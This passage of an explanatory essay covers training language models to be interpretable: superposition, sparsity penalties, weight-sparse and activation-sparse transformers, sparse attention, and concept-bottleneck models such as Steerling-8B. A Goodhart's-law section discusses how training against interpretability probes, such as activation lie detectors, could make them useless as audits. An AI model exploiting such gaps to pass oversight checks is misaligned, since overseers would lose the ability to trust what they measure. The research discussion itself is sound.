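# Why not just train models to be interpretable? The arguments for and against

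## What it means to train a model for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine learning model turns an input into an output. The models are mostly neural networks, and for most of these nobody, including the developers, can give such an explanation in any detail. Researchers usually take a network that developers trained only to perform well and study how it works after training, which is called post-hoc analysis. In interpretability-directed training, developers instead choose the training objective, the architecture or the constraints on the network partly so that people can understand the result. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much it improves understanding and what developers have to give up for it.

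### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The input enters as a list of numbers. For a language model, these numbers represent text cut into short pieces called tokens. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is one position in a layer, with its own incoming and outgoing weights and one activation for each input.

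Training starts from random weights. A formula called the training loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times. Nothing in this procedure favours an internal structure that is easy to understand. It usually produces a dense model, in which almost all weights are nonzero, so nearly every neuron in one layer affects nearly every neuron in the next.

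A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature. Some neurons do, and researchers call them monosemantic. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of most of the current vocabulary. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

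An invented example shows why a network would end up like this. Suppose two features matter, "inside a quotation" and "mentions a Welsh town". Each occurs in one input in 100, independently of the other, and the network has only one neuron available for both. It can give the neuron an activation of +1 for a quotation and −1 for a Welsh town. (The activation can be negative because the ReLU comes only afterwards.) Later layers then recover the quotation from the positive part and the town from the negative part. This fails only when both features occur together, in one input in 10,000, because +1 and −1 cancel and the network misses both. If the neuron represented only quotations, the network would miss every Welsh town, which is one input in 100. Sharing the neuron therefore makes errors a hundred times rarer, but it also means that no single description fits the neuron.

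This trade-off depends on the features being rare. If both were present most of the time, they would constantly interfere, and the network would do better to keep one and drop the other. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks to encode 20 artificial features in 5 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, at first in opposed pairs like the one above. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same toy model, at most *m* features can have directions at right angles to each other in *m* dimensions, so any further feature has to overlap with others.

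Networks can also compute on features that overlap. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature takes two neurons, so the network could handle only 20. When the features were sparse enough, it handled more than 20. Some neurons responded to a single feature while others became highly polysemantic, a mixture that researchers also see in real networks. These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to large ones. But their argument about rarity seems to apply fairly strongly to language models, since they can have information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens.

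### Analysis after training

Researchers have developed several post-hoc tools for reading networks that weren't trained to be interpretable. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. For example, researchers might collect activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements and fit a probe that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

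With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to specify in advance which property they are looking for. They train a second network, the SAE, to represent a model's activations using a few active features from a much longer list, and then to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that the features on the list are the ones that overlap in the model's activations. The sparsity constraint applies only to the SAE, so the model under study doesn't change.

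Researchers use circuit finding to study a network's computation rather than its representations. A circuit is the small set of nodes and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Researchers often find one by pruning the network down to the smallest part that still does the task. They can then check whether the circuit works with everything else switched off, and whether the behaviour fails when they switch off only the circuit. A clear and plausible explanation can still be unfaithful, and these checks give evidence about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model really performs.

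*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2021) compares post-hoc analysis with models that are interpretable by design. Post-hoc analysis cannot harm the performance of an existing model, but critics object to how much computation it takes and doubt that its explanations are robust and faithful. Models that are interpretable by design provide better explanations, but it is a challenge to avoid losing performance.

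### The objective and the role of λ

Much interpretability-directed training fits one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × interpretability penalty

The task loss is what ordinary training minimises. The penalty is a number that is supposed to be low when the model is easy to understand. The developers choose λ (lambda), which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss.

Sparsity, meaning few nonzero values, is the most common basis for a penalty. The two standard measures are L0, which counts the nonzero values, and L1, which adds up their absolute sizes, so the list (0, 3, 0, −0.5) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. L0 is closer to what people mean by sparse, but penalties tend to use L1 because L0 jumps between whole numbers and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Elhage and colleagues report that adding the L1 of the hidden activations to the loss, scaled by a coefficient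 λ, is enough to remove superposition from their toy models, though it raises the task loss. In effect, the network stops representing features whose importance falls below some threshold.

An invented example shows what λ does. Model A has a task loss of 2.00 and a penalty of 50. Model B has a slightly higher task loss, 2.05, but a much lower penalty, 10. Model C gives the same output for every input, so its task loss is 10.00, but its penalty is 0 because it does no internal computation.

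| λ | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 10.00 | A |
| 0.01 | 2.50 | 2.15 | 10.00 | B |
| 1 | 52.00 | 12.05 | 10.00 | C |

At λ = 0.001 the penalty is too cheap to matter and training favours A, just as it would have done without any penalty. At λ = 0.01 it favours B. The changeover comes at λ = 0.00125, where the 40 points of penalty that separate A from B are worth exactly the 0.05 of task loss that separates them in the other direction. At λ = 1 the best model by this formula is one that anybody can understand completely and nobody can use. (Real training moves through a continuum of possible weights and never compares three finished models, but the pull is the same.)

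Elhage and colleagues point out that ordinary training should leave a model with the amount of superposition that minimizes the task loss. The loss is nearly flat around a smooth minimum, so reducing superposition slightly should raise it very little. This argument covers only small reductions, and it doesn't establish how small they must be.

Real objectives are more complicated than the formula. Parekh and colleagues, who train an image classifier together with a second network that explains its outputs, use three penalty terms, each with its own weight. The first encourages the explaining network to agree with the classifier, the second encourages its concepts to retain enough information to rebuild the image, and the third encourages few concepts to be active for any one image while many are used across the data. Training often went badly when they introduced all the terms at once, so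 they phase them in over the first four passes through the data. They also remark that researchers don't agree on which properties to encourage with a penalty. Some methods have no λ because they build the requirement into the network as a hard constraint. Developers still face the trade-off, and they set it by choosing how tight to make the constraint.

### What the phrase covers

People use "training for interpretability" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

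Developers can impose a structure on a model's insides and let training determine which concepts the model learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a language model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This approach relies on the hope that understandable concepts will appear once the structure is right. That amounts to a guess about ontology, the set of parts and categories into which a subject, or a model of it, divides. One objection to the whole programme is that researchers have to discover the right ontology and cannot guess it.

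Supervising named concepts goes further, because the developers also choose what the concepts are. The standard method is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that the model's prediction has to pass through. A bird classifier might first have to estimate "red wings" and "hooked beak", then identify the species from those estimates alone. The penalty in the formula is then the error on the concepts, which requires labelled examples. Steerling-8B is a language model that uses named concepts. The typical weakness of this approach is leakage, where a named concept carries information that its name doesn't mention. If the exact value of "red wings", such as 0.71 rather than 0.74, also encodes the bird's habitat, the label doesn't fully describe the information passing through.

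Developers can also run an interpretability tool, such as a probe, during training and reward or penalise its output. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), discussed in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), penalised a probe's predictions to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In a larger example, *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to judge whether factual claims in a model's text were true and whether the model's corrections succeeded, then used the correction scores as the reward in further training. Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims presented as fact), but attributes only about 10 of those percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. The rest depends on inserting corrections while the model writes.

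Both projects used an interpretability tool to improve a model's behaviour, not to make the model easier to understand, so they are borderline cases of interpretability-directed training as defined above. They are relevant because training with such a tool can change what the model does or how its activations appear when measured with the tool.

### How much is being claimed

Claims about the benefits of such training also differ in strength. The modest claim is that it makes analysis easier, for example by making circuits smaller or by reducing a month of a researcher's work to a day. Elhage and colleagues make roughly this claim when they suggest "hybrid" approaches, in which training reduces superposition somewhat and post-hoc tools decode what is left. To support it, a researcher only has to compare two models of similar ability and show that the same question takes less work to answer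 in the one trained for interpretability.

The claim that training makes analysis reliable is much stronger. A reliable analysis is one that someone could act on, for instance by releasing a model because its circuits contain no route to some harmful behaviour. The explanations must then be faithful, hold on inputs that nobody tried, and be complete, since the behaviour might depend on a part of the model that nobody explained. Elhage and colleagues want a way to enumerate all of a model's features for roughly this reason.

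The strongest claim is that training makes analysis unnecessary because the model's own labelled parts are the explanation. A concept bottleneck without any leakage would come close to this, at least for the step from concepts to prediction, but how the network arrives at the concepts would still need explaining. Evidence that small circuits are easier to find supports the modest claim but not the strongest one.

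### Goodhart's law

All of these methods optimise a number that stands in for understanding, so they are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once it is optimised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

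A model's L1 penalty can fall without the model becoming easier to understand. In a network with ReLU neurons, dividing every activation in a hidden layer by ten and multiplying the layer's outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but cuts the L1 of those activations by 90%. If models A and B above were both rescaled this way, their penalties would drop to 5 and 1, their totals at λ = 0.01 would be 2.05 and 2.06, and training would favour the untidy model again. Developers can prevent this by fixing the scale of the weights, but they may not notice other ways to lower a penalty without making the model more interpretable.

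El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that a long-tailed distribution, where very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, favours the strong form. *Embedded Agency* also describes an "extremal" mechanism, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. One precaution is to inspect the model as well as its score. Gao and colleagues, who mainly measure the size of a model's circuits, call that size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they also worked through the circuits for three tasks by hand.

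Training a model on an interpretability measure is riskier when someone also uses that measure as a safety check. Passing a held-out test is evidence because the test played no part in training. A lie detector that reads a model's activations can be such a test, as long as nobody trained the model to satisfy it. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends such research. The strongest concern he sees is that training on interpretability tools would break the ability to audit models with them. He adds that nobody has yet settled whether the tools are good enough to serve as a test.

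The two sides disagree about how much capability a model has to lose to become understandable, and whether that loss increases as models grow. They also disagree about whether a better score on an interpretability measure means that people understand the model better, and whether an interpretability tool can no longer serve as a held-out test once a model has been trained on it.

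## The case for training sparse models

If dense models are hard to read because of superposition, researchers could train a model that has little reason to overlap its features. Gao and colleagues did this at OpenAI. They describe superposition as the idea that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. If so, it might be possible to train the untangled network directly. OpenAI's post on the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls this its "central research bet".

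Forcing weights to zero gives a network less reason to share neurons between features. A dense network has a limited number of neurons, but each can use all its connections, so the network benefits from sharing. In a weight-sparse network, developers can add neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, so connections are scarce instead of neurons. Suppose that 100 neurons in later layers depend on whether the current token is inside a quotation. If a single position in the network carries that information, they need 100 nonzero weights to read it, one each. If the information is spread over 30 shared positions, they need 3,000. A dense network has those weights anyway, but in a sparse network the shared arrangement uses up thirty times as many of the limited nonzero weights.

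Gao and colleagues also object that circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc method, are readable partly because they abstract away computations that researchers only partly understand. These circuits may therefore reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanisms. In a weight-sparse model, researchers study the neurons and weights the model computes with, which removes one source of unfaithful explanations.

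Sparse models are so expensive to train and run that Gao and colleagues doubt anyone will ever train the most capable models with their method. They hope instead to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, and to learn from it how such systems work in general. OpenAI presents the approach as a complement to post-hoc analysis.

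### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and resemble OpenAI's GPT-2. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Two kinds of layer read from this list and add their results to it. MLP layers contain the neurons and work on one token at a time. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Most of the models in the paper have 8 layers of each kind and 2,048 channels. The models learn to predict the next token of Python code. Gao and colleagues generated this code with larger OpenAI models and kept it fairly simple so that interesting circuits would show up in small networks.

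Each training step first updates all the weights, as usual. The algorithm then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the next step updates it too and may make it large enough to be kept. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

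Imposing the full constraint at once would make the models hard to train, so Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and steadily reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest end up with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. The algorithm also avoids cutting a neuron to fewer than four nonzero weights, since neurons with too few connections tend to go dead and contribute nothing.

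This is a hard limit on L0, so there is no λ to choose. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to L0 that gradient descent can minimise as a penalty, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, and set the rest to zero. Adding some activation sparsity to the sparse weights helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. The models have one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. This table is easy to read, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

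### Measuring how readable the result is

Gao and colleagues count the connections a model needs for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks by hand, and in each one the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, it has to choose between two ways of writing a loop, depending on whether the loop has one variable or two.

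For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that still performs well. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or the place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

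Trying every combination of nodes would take far too long, so the pruning algorithm learns which to keep. It gives each node an adjustable number and keeps the node in the circuit if that number is positive. The model's weights don't change. The algorithm adjusts the numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. This is much like the formula with λ, except that here the penalty selects parts of a finished model. Gradient descent needs a slope, which an on-off switch doesn't provide, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The same selection has to work for every example of the task and at every token.

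The algorithm fixes each node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, rather than at zero. This is called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input, but the rest of the network still receives a typical value from it.

Pruning stops at a target task loss, normally 0.15, which means the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two possible continuations would give 50% and a loss of 0.69. The final score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across tasks, so halving a small circuit improves the score as much as halving a large one, and a few huge circuits can't dominate it. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

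### Smaller circuits at the same loss

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues used a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, meaning that the two predict Python code about equally well. They pruned both in the same way for every task, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller across the range of target losses they tried. Matching the pretraining loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits only because it does less.

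Some of the difference comes from how the score works. If a circuit in a dense model contains 10 neurons that read from the same 10 channels, it has 100 edges, because nearly every possible connection exists. The same nodes in a sparse model might have 15 edges. The pruning algorithm removes nodes but not individual edges, so it can't discard connections in the dense circuit that don't matter. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Still, a researcher explaining the dense circuit does have to deal with those connections, if only to show that they are unimportant. The result is good evidence that training for sparsity makes simple behaviours easier to isolate, but the number 16 doesn't mean "16 times easier to understand".

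Mean ablation shows that a circuit is sufficient for the task, but the circuit could still duplicate something the model normally does elsewhere. Gao and colleagues therefore also ablated only the circuit, and performance on the task fell severely, even though the circuits are a tiny fraction of the model. They accept that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that their circuits would fail stricter tests in which the ablated nodes take varying values instead of a fixed average.

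For a given size of network, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Encouragingly, when Gao and colleagues made the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, both the predictions and the circuits improved. A wider network has more possible places for the same number of connections, so it can express more, and each neuron ends up with fewer connections. This fits the argument about scarcity, since a model with plenty of neurons has less need to share them. But widening networks hasn't yet made the method work for large models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

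### A circuit for closing strings

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues can draw all of it in one diagram. In their data, the opening bracket of a function call and the quotation mark after it form one token, either `("` or `('`. After several tokens of text, the model must predict `")` or `')`.

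The computation starts with the opening token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the network. The embedding marks single and double quotation marks in different residual channels. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types.

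An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer, then carries the type to the end of the string. The head computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token up to that point. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the key is the signal that detects a quotation mark and the value is the signal for its type. The query is a positive constant, so a quotation mark gets a high score whatever the current token is.

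An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the query is 1, the key is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at the 20 other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark. The conversion to weights raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 2,981 for the quotation mark and 1 for each of the others. The quotation mark receives 2,981/3,001 of the weight, or more than 99%, so the head returns a number very close to +1. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −1 and the result close to −1. The final connections make the double closing mark more likely when the result is positive and the single one more likely when it is negative.

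This is a complete algorithm that a programmer would recognise: find the opening mark, copy its type, and print the matching mark. To check that the query is effectively constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training data. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. They also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. Across the whole of the training data, one node is positive inside strings with double marks, negative inside strings with single marks, and near zero elsewhere. They say that they picked this node because it was especially clear, and that not all the nodes are like this.

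Gao and colleagues emphasise that such circuits are global, meaning that one circuit covers every example of the task. Many post-hoc methods produce a separate circuit for each prompt, and a researcher then has to work out what the prompts have in common. Each of Gao and colleagues' circuits still took about a researcher-day of manual work, and they chose simple-looking tasks to examine by hand.

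Gao and colleagues could only partly explain a harder case, in which the model has to track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head appears to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. Later, another head uses the name to find that place and copies the type forward. This outline seems right, but the information is spread over seven attention channels, and not all of them have a clear individual meaning. The researchers also report that, in the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. The sparsity constraint evidently reduces superposition without removing it.

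### Reading single weights

A circuit explains one task, and the researchers chose the tasks above. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead examines whether a single weight has an understandable role across all the text a model normally sees. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places, such as "the token is a letter and follows a quotation mark".

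To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and if putting the weight back only where the rule did not apply repaired at most 25%. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that covers almost everything would pass without explaining anything. They repeated the test on ten samples of text that had not been used to write or choose the rule.

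They applied this to weights from the MLP layers of four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, two models that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. Drori's two models have the same architecture, but only one is sparse.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
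| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer only to nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison, because the other two differ in their training data as well as in sparsity. The sparse story model looks less than twice as interpretable as the dense one on the original text, but more than six times as interpretable on new text. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models were rules that fitted one sample of text and failed on others.

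About 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model still have no reliable rule for when they matter. But about 98% of the model's weights are zero, so only about 2 of every 100 possible connections do anything, and fewer than 2 remain unexplained, compared with more than 98 in the dense model. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on pruning and comes from other researchers, who checked each explanation on new data. It is limited, though, because a rule for when a weight matters doesn't specify what the weight contributes or how it works together with others.

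### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

A model's activations can also be sparse. Each neuron in an activation-sparse model outputs zero on almost every input, though it may have many connections, unlike a neuron in a weight-sparse model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small activation-sparse language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model.

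Their model has five layers and 256 residual channels. Each MLP layer applies ReLU to its neurons, keeps the *K* largest activations for the current token and sets the others to zero, an operation called TopK. The number of neurons in the layer is *M* times 256. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different combinations of *M* and *K*, including dense models without TopK, and concentrated on *M* = 32 and *K* = 8. Each MLP layer then has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active for any one token. (Going twice as wide at the same *K* left 22.9% of the neurons dead, against 3.5% in the model they chose.)

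Neurons should be monosemantic for a reason similar to the one in the weight-sparse case. The model has many neurons, so it gains little from using one to represent several unrelated things. Only eight can be active at a time, so each active neuron should represent something specific about the current token.

To test this, Korznikov and colleagues used a procedure called AutoInterp on 100 randomly chosen neurons. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a description of each neuron from the passages that activate it most. Using only that description, it sorts 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. Half belong in each group, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

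The sparse model scored 0.866. A dense model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and a dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, so extra neurons alone help only a little and most of the gain comes from TopK. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a 43% improvement over the dense model with equal loss, but both scores include the 0.5 that guessing would score. Measured from 0.5, the sparse model's score is about three and a half times as high as that dense model's.

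They also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. The model was trained only on simple stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say a model this small can't represent features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

The neurons also combine into small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When Korznikov and colleagues kept only 11 MLP neurons active and set all others to zero, the model retained about 95% of that probability. When they removed just those 11 instead, the probability fell to about a fifth of its original value. One of the neurons represents the character's hunger. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate"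 less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Over 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach the 95% mark, though for one prompt even 50 were not enough. The evidence that these neurons are necessary is weaker. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", 3 neurons reproduced the prediction, but removing them left about 90% of the original probability. The model had other ways to reach the same answer, so an account of those 3 neurons would have left out most of what supports the prediction. Each circuit is also specific to one prompt, unlike the circuits in Gao and colleagues' models, and contains only MLP neurons, because the attention layers are dense.

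### How compression produces polysemantic neurons

Proponents of sparse training assume that dense models squeeze a larger sparse computation into too few neurons. Korznikov and colleagues observed this in a controlled experiment. They took an MLP layer of 8,192 mostly monosemantic neurons from their sparse model and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They then measured which dense neurons tend to be active when a given sparse neuron is active, and which sparse neurons tend to be active when a given dense neuron is.

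Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, which made up 80% of its total. Each dense neuron corresponded in the same sense to about 150 sparse ones, which is roughly consistent with there being eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones. One dense neuron helped predict four unrelated things: parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". This neuron would be hard to describe in an ordinary model, but here researchers could list its components.

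The weights of the dense neurons were also related to those of the sparse neurons they had absorbed. Korznikov and colleagues compared each dense neuron's weights with a weighted average of the weights of those sparse neurons, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings. They also found that sparse neurons that are often active together map to similar sets of dense neurons. This is harder to interpret, because two sparse neurons active on the same inputs will coincide with the same dense activations whatever the dense layer does with them.

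The experiment shows, in a model of real text instead of artificial features, that compressing a sparse layer produces the kind of polysemantic neuron researchers see in practice. This makes the argument's premise more plausible, but it can't show that ordinary dense models arose this way, since nobody compressed them from a sparse original.

Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer to check post-hoc tools against a known answer. Each neuron, when active, adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight such lists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed for data with this structure. They trained one on the layer's outputs with the correct number of features and the correct number active, then compared each true neuron with its closest match among the SAE's features. The average cosine similarity was only 0.465. An SAE can evidently reconstruct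 activations fairly well from features that the model doesn't use, which supports the worry about abstractions that researchers impose. A transcoder, a similar tool that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, so the result is stronger evidence against SAEs than against post-hoc analysis as a whole.

### Making the attention of an existing model sparse

Both kinds of model described so far are trained from random weights, so they don't build on what an existing model has already learned. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) start from a trained dense model and continue training it until its attention becomes sparse. They make only the flow of information between tokens sparse and leave the weights and neurons dense.

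In an ordinary attention head, every earlier token receives some weight, so some information flows from each of them. Draye and colleagues add a binary gate to each pair of tokens in each head. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate blocks the connection completely. Because the rest of the calculation stays the same, they can load the original model's weights directly and continue training.

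They don't fix the weight of the sparsity penalty in advance. Instead, they choose the highest task loss they are willing to accept, τ (tau), and ask training to open as few gates as possible while staying at or below it:

minimise the number of open gates, subject to task loss ≤ τ

An automatically adjusted multiplier enforces the limit τ on the loss. It grows when the loss is above τ, so training concentrates on better predictions, and shrinks when the loss is below τ, so training closes more gates. The developer then has to decide how much performance to give up, which is easier to judge in advance than a value of λ.

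Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and to OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion. They set τ at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of these targets. Only 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. Most tokens in most heads of the sparse GPT-2 receive no information from any other token. The sparse OLMo largely kept the original's scores on a range of benchmarks. Both targets were a little above the original losses, so the phrase "without sacrificing performance" in the paper's summary is slightly too strong.

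One measure of how easy a model is to analyse is the number of components that account for 90% of its preference for the correct answer on a task. To continue a sequence of letters that had appeared earlier in the prompt, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. In those 9, each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance, a well-known pattern for copying text. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. These wide ranges suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the task and on whether one counts heads or connections.

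Sparse attention also makes other post-hoc tools more useful. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 and traced how features influence each other. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they examined which attention heads carry influence from the features for "large" to the prediction "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of that influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the dense one. Closed gates contribute nothing, so the software can skip them, which cut the time to analyse a prompt from several hours to several minutes. The hybrid approach that Elhage and colleagues suggested looks practical on this evidence.

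Making a model sparse changes how it computes, rather than just removing the unimportant parts. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for the same task in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2, only 40–50% were the same. For individual connections between tokens, the overlap was 5–10%, not far above the 2–5% they found between randomly matched heads. They regard this as a success because they wanted to reorganise the computation into something simpler. But a circuit found in the sparse version may not accurately describe the original, so a developer who wants to rely on such circuits has to deploy the sparse version.

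## The case for training with named concepts

Sparse training doesn't specify which concepts the model learns, so researchers still have to work out what each neuron or circuit stands for. Developers can instead decide first which explanations they want, such as "this word was likely because the text is about sports", and then train the model so that explanations of this kind are true of it.

Training with named concepts comes from classification. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models predict a label from named concepts alone. Their training combines a concept loss, which penalizes errors in the concepts, with a prediction loss, which penalizes errors in the label.

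If the step from concepts to label is linear, anyone can check its arithmetic. Suppose a bird classifier computes the score for a species as 3 × "red wings" − 2 × "hooked beak". With activations of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. A user who sees that the wings are brown can set "red wings" to 0, and the score drops to −0.2.

A short list of concepts may be enough to tell birds apart, but it can't cover everything a model needs to write text. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second channel, for unlabeled concepts, to a generative model, along with a loss that discourages this channel from repeating the named concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters, uses the same design. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

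Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and the full technical report in June. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, so the results below are the company's own unless another source is named. Outsiders can run the model, but they couldn't repeat the training because Guide Labs left the training code out of its first release.

### Building the concept library

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that covered web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, so they built one called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model then gave each chunk short tags for its topic, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about the video game Pokémon received "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

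This produced about 14 million different tags. Madsen and colleagues grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, such as one containing "missing pet" and "missing dog". They discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model rated as incoherent, had the model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. The list used in training has 33,732 entries. Nearly all describe content, but about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment.

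A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. A language model rated the relevance of these labels from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. On chunks held out from training, the average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the original tags. Steerling-8B therefore learns to treat another model's predictions as correct, though many of them are only loosely related to the text.

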